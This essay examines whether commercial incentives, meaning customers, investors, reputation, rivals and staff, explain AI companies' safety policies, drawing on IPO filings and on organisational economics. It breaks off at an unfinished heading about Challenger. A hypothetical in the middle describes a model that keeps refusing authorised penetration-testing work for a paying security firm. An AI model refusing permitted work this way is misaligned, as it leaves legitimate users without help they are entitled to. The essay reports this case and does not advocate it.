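# How far commercial incentives explain AI companies' safety policies

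## What are AI companies' safety policies, and what would it mean for sales to explain them?

AI companies set rules for who may use their models and for what, how the models should behave, and how cautiously they release new models. The law requires some of these rules, but the companies adopt many of them voluntarily and can change them. The companies discussed here are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI) and xAI (Grok). Companies usually cite safety as the reason for their rules, while critics often point to customers, investors or public image. The sales explanation is the claim that a company holds a safety position because of its expected effect on revenue. Whether that is true depends on the position and, more than people in the debate tend to notice, on what "because" means.

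### Four kinds of position

A usage policy is a developer's published set of rules for what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned using Claude to promote a political candidate or lobby officials, and allowed the company to suspend the accounts of those who did. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed that ban to uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns, after users told the company that the blanket rule also blocked policy research and civic education.

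Rules for model behaviour cover what the model itself does. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, Anthropic points to Claude's Constitution, which describes the values, knowledge and behaviour it wants Claude to have. A company may close a customer's account after they break a usage policy, but it applies behaviour rules earlier, by training the model, and customers see the effect in the model's answers and refusals.

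When deciding about the release of a new model, AI developers usually refer to their own safety frameworks, documents that say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards must follow. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automating research; when a model reaches one, Anthropic must add security and deployment safeguards. In December 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would hold back a model that was too capable and not yet ready. She called this a promise OpenAI must be able to make in person to customers, regulators and governments, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*.

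Companies also take public stances on regulation and on what the whole industry should do. Anthropic has called for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the most advanced work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz examined how far the company commits to this in its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The commercial difference is large, because a company that adopts a restriction alone can lose customers to its rivals, but those customers have nowhere else to go if the restriction binds everyone.

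### How money reaches a safety policy

AI developers earn their money in different ways. Anthropic depends mostly on businesses that pay for each unit of text the models process, though it also sells monthly subscriptions, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September. Most of these are enterprise customers, meaning businesses or public bodies that buy access under contract. Individual subscribers matter partly because they can lead to sales to their employers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's description of them as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", people who try Claude at home and then press for it at work.

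OpenAI has a much larger public audience, and most of it pays nothing. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The company also sells to businesses and began showing advertisements in 2026. Friar put advertising revenue at $3 billion a year, but she extrapolated this from a single day, Cyber Monday, and warned against making too much of it. Even this generous estimate is only about 6% of the roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue reported in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising on services older than their chatbots, and Google also sells cloud computing. xAI sells subscriptions to Grok and access for software developers.

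The sales explanation predicts different policies for companies that make money in different ways. A company that charges banks and software firms by usage has reason to write rules that a corporate legal department can accept. A company that sells advertising has reason to keep people in conversation, but also to avoid conversations that would embarrass an advertiser.

Commercial pressure reaches safety policies most directly through customers. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, with none above 10%. (The New Republic attributes about a fifth to two clients; if that covers the same months, each must account for close to 10%.) A customer that large can ask for an exception as well as threaten to leave. Anthropic already allowed for some exceptions in its 2024 policy,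 where it reserved the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judged the safeguards adequate.

Investors care about future revenue, so they can influence a company years before it makes the sales. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a tension for AI companies, whose value depends on the continued spread of a technology that their own developers say could cause worldwide harm. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust of financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of its board. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that the trust helps insulate its mission from "short-term commercial and shareholder pressures", so the company evidently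 expects such pressures, whether or not the trust protects against them.

Reputation affects revenue mostly through other people's decisions, such as whether a hospital signs a contract, a regulator investigates, or a parent cancels a subscription. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business.

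Rivals matter because a customer refused by one company can go to another. They are also hard to separate from the other channels. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes. Google could object to one of Anthropic's rules as a shareholder, supplier, distributor or competitor, and an outsider might have trouble telling which.

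The last channel is staff retention. Few people can train these models, and some of them chose their employer for its safety commitments. A company that dropped a commitment could lose researchers, fall behind schedule and then lose sales. This channel complicates the sales explanation. If managers keep an expensive rule only because their engineers would otherwise resign, they are protecting revenue, but the rule exists because of what the engineers believe.

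### Three meanings of "sales explain this policy"

The claim that sales explain a policy can mean any of three things. The motive claim is that the people who made the decision had revenue in mind. The dependence claim is that they would have decided differently if the effect on revenue had been different. The survival claim is that, across the industry, companies with other policies would have failed or stopped competing, so the policies still in force are the profitable ones, whatever the people who wrote them had in mind.

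Evidence for one of these claims often gets used for another. On 3 December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue", meaning future revenue that counts for less the later it arrives, was now the company's north star. He asked them to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. Outsiders seldom get better evidence that a company's leaders have revenue in mind. But nothing in the reported memo shows that OpenAI loosened or tightened any safety rule, and Brockman also told staff to resist commercial pressures "which get in the way of the mission", according to Mint. Supporting the dependence claim would require evidence of a rule that changed when its commercial effect changed, or of two similar rules with different commercial effects and different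 outcomes.

A company can have a commercial motive for a safety policy that it would adopt even without that motive. For example, an executive might want to restrict a model on safety grounds, learn that banks will like the restriction, and tell the board so. She had revenue in mind, but she would have gone ahead anyway. Friar's remark about holding models back shows that she clearly sees caution helps OpenAI keep its customers' trust, but it doesn't show what the company would do if customers stopped caring.

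A policy can also depend on demand even if the people who wrote it had no commercial motive. For example, the staff who narrowed Anthropic's rule on political content may have read the complaints and thought only about being fair to researchers and teachers. But complaints come from people who want to use the product, so without demand for political writing there would have been few complaints and perhaps no change. The company's short account of the change is equally consistent with this explanation and a commercial one.

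The survival claim needs evidence from many companies over a long time, but the AI industry has only a handful of companies and a few years of evidence. Some critics argue that frontier development takes so much capital that only companies that put profit first can keep doing it. If they are right, leaders' sincerity would make little difference to which policies last. So far, though, sales have not decided which companies survive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah, and PYMNTS reports that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Investors covered the difference. Any selection among companies has therefore depended on investors' expectations of future sales, which is a less strict test than sales themselves. It also eliminates only policies expensive enough to bankrupt a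 company. A rule that costs 1% of revenue could last for years, and we could learn very little from its survival about why anyone adopted it.

### The diagnostic case

Most safety policies cannot show whether a company was motivated by money or by safety, because a company that cared only about money and one that cared a great deal about safety would both have adopted them. In a hypothetical example, a developer with revenue of $10 billion is considering two restrictions, A and B, that would reduce risk by the same amount. Each would attract some buyers who prefer a stricter supplier and drive away some whose requests the company would refuse.

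| | Gain from cautious buyers | Loss from refused buyers | Net effect | Profit-seeking firm | Safety-minded firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3% | 1% | +2% ($200 million) | adopts | adopts |
| Policy B | 1% | 3% | −2% (−$200 million) | declines | adopts, if the safety gain seems worth $200 million |

If the developer adopts A, a critic will point to the $200 million and the company will point to the reduced risk. Both are real, so an observer can't tell which one motivated the decision. Only B distinguishes the two kinds of firm, because expected revenue and the stated safety aim favor opposite choices. A decision with this kind of conflict is a diagnostic case. It bears most directly on the dependence claim, since a firm that adopts B has shown that a bad revenue forecast was not enough to stop it. It doesn't show whether firms that behave this way survive.

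As a rough illustration, suppose an observer initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be safety-minded or profit-seeking. Suppose also that 95% of firms of either kind would adopt A, that 60% of safety-minded firms would adopt B (the rest doubt that it is worth the cost), and that 5% of profit-seeking firms would adopt B by miscalculation. If the firm adopts A, the probability that it is safety-minded stays at 50%. If it adopts B, the probability rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. If it declines B, the probability falls only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%, because many safety-minded firms would also decline. With these numbers, adopting a costly restriction is stronger evidence of a safety motive than declining it is of a commercial motive.

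Real cases are messier than B, because the net effect on profit has to include every channel. A restriction that loses customers may still pay for itself if it helps the company keep researchers or reassures investors. The effect also depends on how far ahead the company looks. Suppose B costs $200 million this year and brings in $300 million of extra business in five years, once buyers trust the company. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that gain is worth about $235 million today, so a profit-seeking firm would adopt B. At 20%, it is worth about $121 million, so the firm would not. Adopting B is therefore evidence of a motive other than profit only if the company is impatient. Constantin reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff to plan around six months rather than two years. If managers there apply that horizon to safety decisions too, more of their cautious decisions will count as real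 sacrifices.

The test also needs the company's forecast at the time of the decision, because the later result is a poor substitute. Suppose the developer adopts B expecting to lose 2% of its revenue, but a month later a scandal at a rival drives customers to it and revenue rises by 5%. Anyone who looks only at the accounts will think the company chose B for commercial reasons, although it expected B to lose money. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake when a company adopts A to make money, loses money through bad luck, and then appears to have accepted the loss on principle.

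Outsiders rarely see such forecasts. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay looks like a candidate for B. To classify it, one would have to know how much the company expected both the delay and a security failure to cost, since a stolen or uncontrolled model would also be bad for business. A prospectus is an imperfect source for either number. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic used its filing to play down its willingness to accept real costs for safety and to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the company will make its sacrifices look small to investors, though it has every reason to make them look large to the public. An internal estimate from before the decision would be better evidence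 than its statements to either audience.

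## Do companies choose their policies by maximising profit?

In practice, AI companies cannot choose their policies by maximising profit, because nobody knows what every possible policy would earn. If they always chose the most profitable policy, outsiders could infer their motive by working out which policy would earn the most, without seeing internal forecasts. Some economists think this lack of knowledge hardly matters, because competition removes companies that choose badly and the survivors end up looking as if they had done the calculation. Other researchers, who have studied how organisations reach decisions, think the process changes the result. Competition between AI developers is currently too weak to show that any particular safety policy is the most profitable one, but revenue can still push many of their decisions in the same direction.

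### Why companies might behave as if they maximised profit

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) pointed out that a company cannot maximise profit in advance, because anything it does could turn out in several ways. One product might earn more on average but risk bankrupting the company, while another earns less but is safer. The company can prefer one to the other, but neither maximises profit.

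Alchian therefore looked at which companies survive. He argued that companies act differently from one another, whether through planning, habit or luck, and that some of what they do is profitable. Unprofitable companies eventually close, while profitable ones survive and grow, and others copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common. After a while, most of the remaining companies will be doing profitable things, even if none of them knows why those things are profitable.

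He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, without knowing their reasons. AI policies could change in a similar way. If insurers stopped covering hospitals that used loosely restricted models, developers with strict medical rules would gain customers, and the average rule in the industry would become stricter even if no developer changed its own.

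Milton Friedman later used a similar argument to defend the standard economic model of the firm. He compared a company to an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by assuming that he knows the physics and does the calculations, although he does neither. The assumption works because someone who could not make those shots would not be an expert. Friedman argued that, likewise, a company that strayed far from the most profitable course would probably not stay in business for long. Economists can therefore predict what companies do by assuming that they maximise expected returns, an approach known as "as-if maximisation". Friedman judged the assumption by its predictions and thought that asking managers for their reasons was an almost useless test.

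If Friedman was right that companies behave as if they were maximising profit, whatever their motives, an AI company's account of its own motives tells us very little, and so does a leaked memo about revenue. The relevant evidence is whether its rules change when their effect on profit changes. But a critic who relies on Friedman also has to give up the accusation of cynicism. As-if maximisation is a version of the survival claim, so it would hold just as well in an industry run entirely by sincere people, provided the market had removed those whose beliefs were unprofitable.

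Friedman's conclusion also doesn't follow from Alchian's premises. According to Alchian, firms need positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. A firm can outperform its competitors without maximising profit if they aren't maximising it either. Suppose the most profitable policies would give an AI developer a profit margin of 30%, and the three developers in the market earn 12%, 9% and 4%. All three survive, even though each has policies far less profitable than the best available.

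Economists still read Alchian both ways. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, stress that he thought firms cannot rationally maximise profit, although economists can model them as if they did. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists celebrate his article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation. Alchian warned that an economist might be "pushing his luck too far" in expecting companies to converge on the best action.

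He doubted this partly because companies can learn by trial and error only if they can compare results. He compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of the rock it is on but may never find the top of the mound. If the surroundings keep changing, the grasshopper cannot tell whether its last move took it upwards. This problem is unusually severe for AI developers. A company that tightens a usage policy in March and releases a much better model in April will see its revenue rise, but it will have trouble working out how the policy affected that revenue.

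A company can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and someone who met only those players might credit them with great skill. Alchian advised against drawing any conclusion from a company's long life without knowing how many companies started and what risks they took.

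### Do investors leave only profit-maximisers at the frontier?

Some critics who work on AI safety apply a version of the survival argument to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. They argue that a company that wants to influence how AI develops has to stay at the frontier, because otherwise it can't study the most advanced models or attract the best researchers. Staying there takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and a few big investors can finance it, and these backers want a return. If they suspect that a developer might hold back a model for altruistic reasons, they will fund a rival or build their own. So even a company whose founders care mostly about safety has to act like a profit-maximiser, or a company that does will take its place.

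These critics expect companies to drop their safety frameworks when the frameworks become inconvenient, and they advise governments to treat the companies' policy work as lobbying. They accept that profit can favour technical safety research, because reliable models sell better, and they worry mainly about rules that outsiders would impose. Their best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered to hire him and his colleagues, and he was back within days.

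Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on investors to cover their losses, but the fact that investors want a return is weak evidence that they insist on the most profitable policy. Investors can't predict any better than managers how much a rule on election content or medical advice will earn, and few would withdraw billions of dollars over such a rule. Some may prefer caution, since a disaster could destroy their investment.

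Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but it could threaten to take its money and computing power elsewhere. The critics have a point when they take this as proof that formal control matters little. Such a threat is an effective response to the sudden removal of a chief executive, but it is a clumsy way to influence the wording of a usage policy. Their argument therefore works best for decisions that threaten a large part of a company's value, such as refusing to release its main model for a year, and much less well for most of the rules that customers encounter.

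### How a company with limited information changes a rule

Herbert Simon proposed replacing the profit-maximiser with a decision-maker who has bounded rationality, meaning limited information, time and ability to calculate. Such a person can satisfice, which means deciding what would be good enough, considering the options one at a time and taking the first that qualifies. The order of the options then affects the outcome. Suppose a company will accept any rule that costs less than 1% of revenue and satisfies its lawyers. If two drafts qualify, it will adopt the one it reads first, even if the other is both safer and more profitable.

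Simon, James March and Richard Cyert belonged to a group of researchers known as the Carnegie School. *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (Augier, 2009) describes their decision-makers as having several goals, which sometimes can't be measured on a common scale, and as having to search for alternatives instead of choosing from a fixed list. Cyert and March applied these ideas to companies in their 1963 book, *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. They described a company as a coalition of groups that want different things, so its "goals" are whatever the groups have most recently agreed on. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists four features of how such a company makes decisions: problem-driven search, quasi-resolution of conflict, uncertainty avoidance and organisational learning.

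The developer's usage policy bans customers from using its model to write code that exploits security flaws. Nobody has reviewed the ban for a year, because nobody important has complained. Then a security firm that pays $40 million a year threatens to leave because the model keeps refusing to help its staff break into clients' computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The threat prompts a problem-driven search, in which the developer looks for alternatives only to the rule the customer mentioned.

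The sales team is $30 million short of its target and proposes lifting the ban for all enterprise customers. The safety team objects that criminals can open business accounts too. The lawyers want customers to accept liability for any damage. The policy team, which deals with governments, recently told a legislative committee that the company helps nobody write such code, and it needs an answer to give if the committee asks again. Nobody knows how much revenue would make up for an embarrassing hearing, and nobody tries to work it out, because each team just has a minimum it will accept.

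One of the lawyers then suggests exempting security firms whose identity the company has checked, as long as they accept liability and let the company keep records of their use. Sales keeps its customer, the safety team can investigate misuse, and the policy team can describe the exemption as narrow, so the teams agree and the discussion ends. A separate model for security work, sold only to vetted firms, might have brought in $70 million a year and been easier to monitor, but nobody had proposed it by then.

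The liability clause is an example of uncertainty avoidance. The chance of serious misuse would be hard to estimate, so the company makes the customer responsible instead of estimating it.

In the autumn, sales begins offering large customers zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. The security firm accepts this term when it renews, although its exemption depends on the developer keeping those records. The developer has met one demand in spring and another in autumn without ever comparing them, which Cyert and March called quasi-resolution of conflict. Meanwhile, the exemption has caused no visible trouble, so sales raises its target and offers the same terms to biotechnology companies, although nobody designed the terms for them. This is organisational learning, but the safety team may not welcome it.

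The company would not have reopened the rule that spring without a threat from a $40 million customer, so the exemption depended on revenue. But revenue does not explain why the company rejected the first proposal, which would have pleased more customers, or why it never considered the separate model, which might have earned more. Commercial pressure probably explains when a company like this reviews a rule better than it explains the new wording. It also affects which rules the company reviews, because customers write in about requests that the model refused, and hardly anyone writes in about a harm that a rule prevented. A company that reviews its rules only when somebody complains may therefore loosen them more often than it tightens them, even if nobody intends this.

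### What would each picture of the company predict?

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) set out three ways to explain a government's decision. In a rational-actor explanation, the government acts like one person choosing the best means to an end. In an organisational-process explanation, the decision results from the routines that its agencies follow. In a bureaucratic-politics explanation, it results from bargaining between officials whose interests and power differ.

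Suppose an AI company delays a model by six weeks. If the company is a rational actor, it expected releasing on time to cost more than the delay, and it would have released on time if it had expected the opposite. If the delay came from a routine, such as a test schedule that takes six weeks, the company's other models should wait about as long, however dangerous they are. If it came from internal politics, the outcome depended on who took part in the decision, and the company might release the next model sooner if the head of safety resigns.

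Allison's rational actor need not be seeking profit. A company that cared only about preventing disasters could also choose the best means to its end, so evidence of careful calculation is not evidence of a profit motive. Allison's explanations can also overlap. Working out every release from scratch is expensive, so a profit-seeking company has good reason to use routines, and the person who wrote the test schedule may have had customers in mind. Allison emphasised how difficult it is to prove why a government did something. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) criticises all three of his models, so it is safer to use them as a list of things to look for than as a theory of how companies behave.

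Robert Kagan and John Scholz asked a narrower question: why do businesses break the law? They interviewed American regulators and companies in the late 1970s, without claiming that their sample was representative, and found that people's answers reflected three images of the offending corporation. These images can also explain why an AI company might break its own voluntary policies, even though those policies are not laws.

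| Image | Why the company breaks a rule | What we would expect from an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral calculator | Breaking the rule pays more than the likely penalty costs | It drops a safety commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, especially if outsiders can't easily check |
| Political citizen | Its managers think the rule is unreasonable | It argues openly against rules it dislikes, and keeps some costly rules that it believes in |
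| Incompetent organisation | Its managers fail to supervise staff or to understand what the rule requires | It misses its own tests or deadlines even when meeting them would have been cheap |

The right response to a violation depends on which image fits the company. Heavier fines may work on a company that weighs them against the profit from breaking the rule, but they will do little for managers who don't know what their staff are doing, and they may anger managers who have a reasonable objection to the rule. Kagan and Scholz thought that a regulator who relied on one image for every company would do harm where it was wrong.

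The images are harder to tell apart in practice. Kagan and Scholz acknowledged that a calculating company that thinks far enough ahead about its reputation will behave much like a good citizen. They also noted that managers who break a rule for money may afterwards persuade themselves that the rule was unreasonable. One of their examples was the tyre maker Firestone, which skipped some tests of a new tyre, apparently in part because its sales staff wanted to stop foreign competitors from gaining market share. That could be calculation, or poor management that let the sales staff decide about testing. Outsiders would face the same question about an AI company that cut short its safety tests to keep up with a rival.

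Some evidence suggests that companies don't purely maximise profit. Scholz (1997) reports that workplace safety improves after American inspectors impose penalties, but that the size of the penalty has little effect. A profit-maximising company would respond more to a larger fine, but one that starts looking for solutions when it has a problem might respond to any fine, because the fine gets managers' attention. If AI companies behave similarly, a small, certain penalty for breaking a published commitment might influence them more than a large one that they don't expect to pay.

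Commercial pressure can also affect conduct when nobody calculates what is most profitable. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe research on strain, in which market pressure and blocked opportunities push companies, and the people who work for them, towards breaking the law. For example, an engineer might shorten a safety test because everyone is behind schedule, without knowing what a delay would cost. Market pressure would have contributed to her decision even though she was not acting as an amoral calculator.

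### If companies are imperfect, can sales still explain their policies?

Firms are neither perfectly informed nor concerned only with profit, but a defender of an AI company can't conclude from this research that sales don't explain a particular policy. Commuters don't know every fare and care about comfort as well as cost, yet fewer of them take the train when fares go up.

Companies don't always act to maximise profit, so the fact that a policy is profitable doesn't by itself show that a company adopted it for profit. Critics who make this common inference need further evidence about the particular policy. Companies could still favour profitable policies on average.

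Suppose a developer considers 200 safety proposals, of which 100 would raise its revenue and 100 would lower it. It decides half of each group on grounds unrelated to revenue, such as law, fairness or the danger involved, and adopts half of those. It decides the rest by forecasting whether each would raise or lower revenue, and 20% of its forecasts are wrong.

| | Proposals that would raise revenue | Proposals that would lower revenue |
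|---|---|---|
| Adopted on other grounds | 25 | 25 |
| Adopted because of the forecast | 40 | 10 |
| Total adopted | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

This developer is badly informed and has mixed motives, but it is still almost twice as likely to adopt a proposal that raises revenue as one that lowers it. Whether a policy is profitable does not reliably show why the developer adopted it. It adopted 25 of the 65 profitable policies (38%) for reasons other than money, and it expected 10 of the 35 unprofitable ones to make money.

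Poor information and mixed motives weaken revenue's influence on a company's policies, but they would remove it only if the company's revenue forecasts were no better than chance or the company ignored them completely. A company that has to keep raising money is unlikely to ignore them.

Someone who saw all 200 decisions could measure how much revenue influenced them overall, but would still have to look at the company's reasoning to explain any one of them. Anyone, including the company's defenders, can fairly ask for evidence about a particular case, and the fact that companies are complicated is not such evidence.

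### When can a company afford to give up profit?

Organisational slack is the resources a company has beyond what it needs to survive. Cyert and March used the idea to explain why companies often pay higher wages or dividends, or charge lower prices, than they have to. A company can pay for a safety policy out of the same surplus. Augier adds that slack affects how organisations search for alternatives. When slack shrinks, a company may review a safety rule that nobody questioned before, even if the danger hasn't changed.

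Outside capital provides some of this slack. Friedman allowed an exception to his argument for businesses that receive money from outside, which can survive without maximising their returns. AI developers have normally relied on such money, and Google and Meta can also fund their AI work with advertising profits.

How much profit a developer can give up for safety depends on what else its investors could do with their money. Suppose they have put in $20 billion and expect a return of 25% a year, but would stay for 15%. The developer could give up as much as $2 billion a year for safety before they left. If a rival with similar risks offers them 22%, that amount falls to $600 million. Critics are therefore right that investors discipline AI companies, but the strength of that discipline varies with the competition for capital. It may be weakest during a boom, when many investors are competing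 to fund a few developers.

Founder control also weakens the pressure to maximise profit. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can't replace him. Anthropic's trustees, who elect most of its board, may have a similar effect. This protection lets leaders put safety before profit, but it also lets them put speed, prestige or a personal rivalry first. When the pressure is weak, we learn more from what a company's leaders want, and some of them may want things that are worse for safety than profit is.

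A fast-growing company can lose much more revenue by delaying its growth than by turning away a few customers. If a restriction permanently lowers a developer's revenue by 2%, and that revenue triples every year, the developer reaches any given level of sales only about a week later than it would have without the restriction. A mature company growing at 5% a year would reach it about five months later. But if a safety delay sets back all of a company's growth by one month, the fast-growing developer's revenue will be almost 9% lower at any later date, compared with 0.4% for the mature company. If revenue drives their decisions, fast-growing AI developers are likely to be fairly willing to lose a few customers to a usage policy, and much less willing to keep a promise to wait.

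## How well do firms optimise in practice?

Companies often miss available profits even when they set prices or run factories, where results are much easier to measure than the effects of an AI developer's safety rule. Researchers have estimated some of these losses by comparing what companies did with what they could have done. Histories of safety failures also describe how commercial pressure can make a decision more dangerous even if nobody involved weighs lives against money. But in some cases documents and interviews show that executives knowingly put sales first, so outsiders can't assume either that a company planned a harmful policy or that it adopted one by mistake.

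### Why had Indian textile firms not adopted profitable practices?

If companies already did whatever paid best, free advice on running a factory would be worth very little to them. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Does Management Matter?*, a study of large textile firms in India. They gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared these with plants that did not get it. Random selection ruled out the possibility that better managers had simply been keener to ask for help.

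The advice raised productivity by 17% in the first year, as the plants improved their quality and efficiency and kept less stock. Within three years it had also led firms to open more plants. The exact size of the productivity gain is uncertain, since Bloom and colleagues estimated it at about 10% in a preliminary 2010 draft. The consulting was also free, so the gain overstates what firms would have earned if they had paid for it. Still, either figure is large for practices that the owners could have adopted years earlier.

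Lack of information was the main reason the firms had not adopted these practices. In a 2011 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues report that many of the firms did not know at first that the practices existed, or what effect they would have. Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms, apparently because well-managed firms were too short of managers' time to expand quickly and take their customers.

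AI developers are better informed than these firms in some ways. They employ analysts, and their investors and largest customers tell them what rivals offer. A developer probably knows if banks want a particular contract term, but it could easily be unaware of potential customers who read its usage policy, saw that it banned what they wanted to do, and never got in touch.

### How much profit do retailers give up on prices?

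Companies may fail to optimise even the prices they set every day. *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2019) examines sales records from American supermarkets, drugstores and general retailers, and finds that most chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although the stores have very different customers and competitors.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow then estimated how sensitive each store's customers are to price. A chain that sells a box of cereal for $4 everywhere might earn more by charging $4.40 in a wealthy suburb and $3.70 in a poorer town. The researchers compared actual prices with the most profitable ones for each store and estimated that the median chain gives up about $16 million of profit a year. Differences in average prices between chains were roughly what profit maximisation would predict, so chains seem to get their overall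 price level about right but lose money by varying prices too little between stores. The researchers discuss several explanations and highlight managers' inertia and concern for the brand's image.

The $16 million figure is only as reliable as the ideal prices used to calculate it. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of 11 million observations of digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets. The study found that national pricing can be more profitable for large chains, depending on the competition they face. One possible reason is that if a chain cuts its price in one town, a rival there may do the same, and both would lose money. A chain with one national price has less reason to start a local price war.

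Applying the same usage policy to every customer can make commercial sense for an AI developer, even if it could perhaps earn more by writing separate rules for hospitals, game studios and law firms. A single policy is cheaper to enforce and makes exceptions easier to refuse, because a company that grants one bank an exception will have to explain to the next bank why it can't have one. Outsiders who know only about the lost customers could mistake this policy for a blunder or a sacrifice.

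### How does an airline with a single goal misprice its flights?

Airlines should be good at setting prices, since they employ specialists for it and can see every booking. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) examines a large US airline's bookings, forecasts and pricing program, which the airline shared on condition that it not be named. The study covers nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years.

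Three departments contribute to each price. Network planning decides where the airline flies and how many seats it has. The pricing department sets a list of possible fares. Revenue management forecasts how many people will want to fly. A computer program then uses all this to calculate how many seats to sell at each fare. It treats every flight separately, without accounting for competitors' fares or the airline's other flights that day. The airline had hardly changed the program in 25 years.

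The departments' contributions don't fit together. In 98% of the sample, the airline would have earned more by raising the lowest fare on the menu, according to revenue management's own estimates. When a plane has plenty of empty seats, the program offers that fare anyway. Revenue management knows about the problem but controls neither the menu nor the program, so its analysts exaggerate their forecasts, which are on average 15% higher than actual demand. The program then holds seats back for the extra passengers and charges more for the rest. Even with the exaggerated forecasts, 38% of flights are still priced too low by the department's own estimates.

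Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated that revenue would fall if revenue management exaggerated its forecasts less while the other departments carried on as before. If it exaggerated them over 50% more, revenue would rise by less than 1%. Like Alchian's grasshopper, the airline is near the top of its own rock and can't reach a higher one by small steps. In the earlier example of a developer with a $40 million security customer, the teams wanted different things, but the researchers found no sign of that at the airline. All its departments wanted it to make money, and they still could not agree on consistent inputs.

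To estimate the cost, the researchers simulated an airline with a single decision-maker who has accurate forecasts and allows for later price changes. It earned 14% more revenue. But the calculation grows so quickly that they could run it only for routes with at most two flights a day, and the real airline could not run it for its whole network. So the 14% includes revenue that no airline could have collected with existing computers. The detailed data also come from one company, although job advertisements show that other major airlines, hotels and car rental firms divide the work in the same way.

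Assuming that the airline maximises profit also leads to mistakes about its passengers. The researchers estimated from bookings that a 1% increase in fares would reduce sales by about 1%. When they instead assumed that the existing fares maximised profit and inferred passengers' price sensitivity from them, the estimated reduction was about 4%, because such low fares would make sense only if passengers were very price-sensitive. The fares were low because of how the departments and the program worked together.

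People can easily reason about AI companies in the same way. Suppose a developer refuses to write campaign advertisements because an employee copied the rule from another company's policy three years ago, and no customer has ever mentioned such advertisements. A critic who assumes that every rule is the most profitable one available will still conclude that business customers must object to them.

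### What can a costly rule tell us if companies make mistakes?

If companies often miss profits, a rule that costs a company money is weaker evidence that the company cares about safety. The earlier 92% confidence that a firm with such a rule was safety-minded assumed that only 5% of profit-seeking firms would adopt it by mistake. None of these studies measures how often companies make mistakes about safety rules, but 5% may well be too low. If 30% of profit-seeking firms adopted the rule by mistake, and the share of safety-minded firms with the rule stayed at 60%, the confidence would fall to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or about 67%.

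A company's response to learning what a policy costs is better evidence of its motives. The Indian firms adopted better practices once somebody had explained them, which suggests that they had not been attached to the old ones. If an AI developer drops a restriction as soon as a customer points out how much it costs, the restriction probably survived until then because nobody had checked the cost. If the developer reviews the figures and renews the restriction, ignorance of the cost no longer explains it. Leaving the restriction in place without actively renewing it is weaker evidence, because a busy manager can know about a cost for years without acting on it.

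### How did NASA come to accept the risk that destroyed Challenger?

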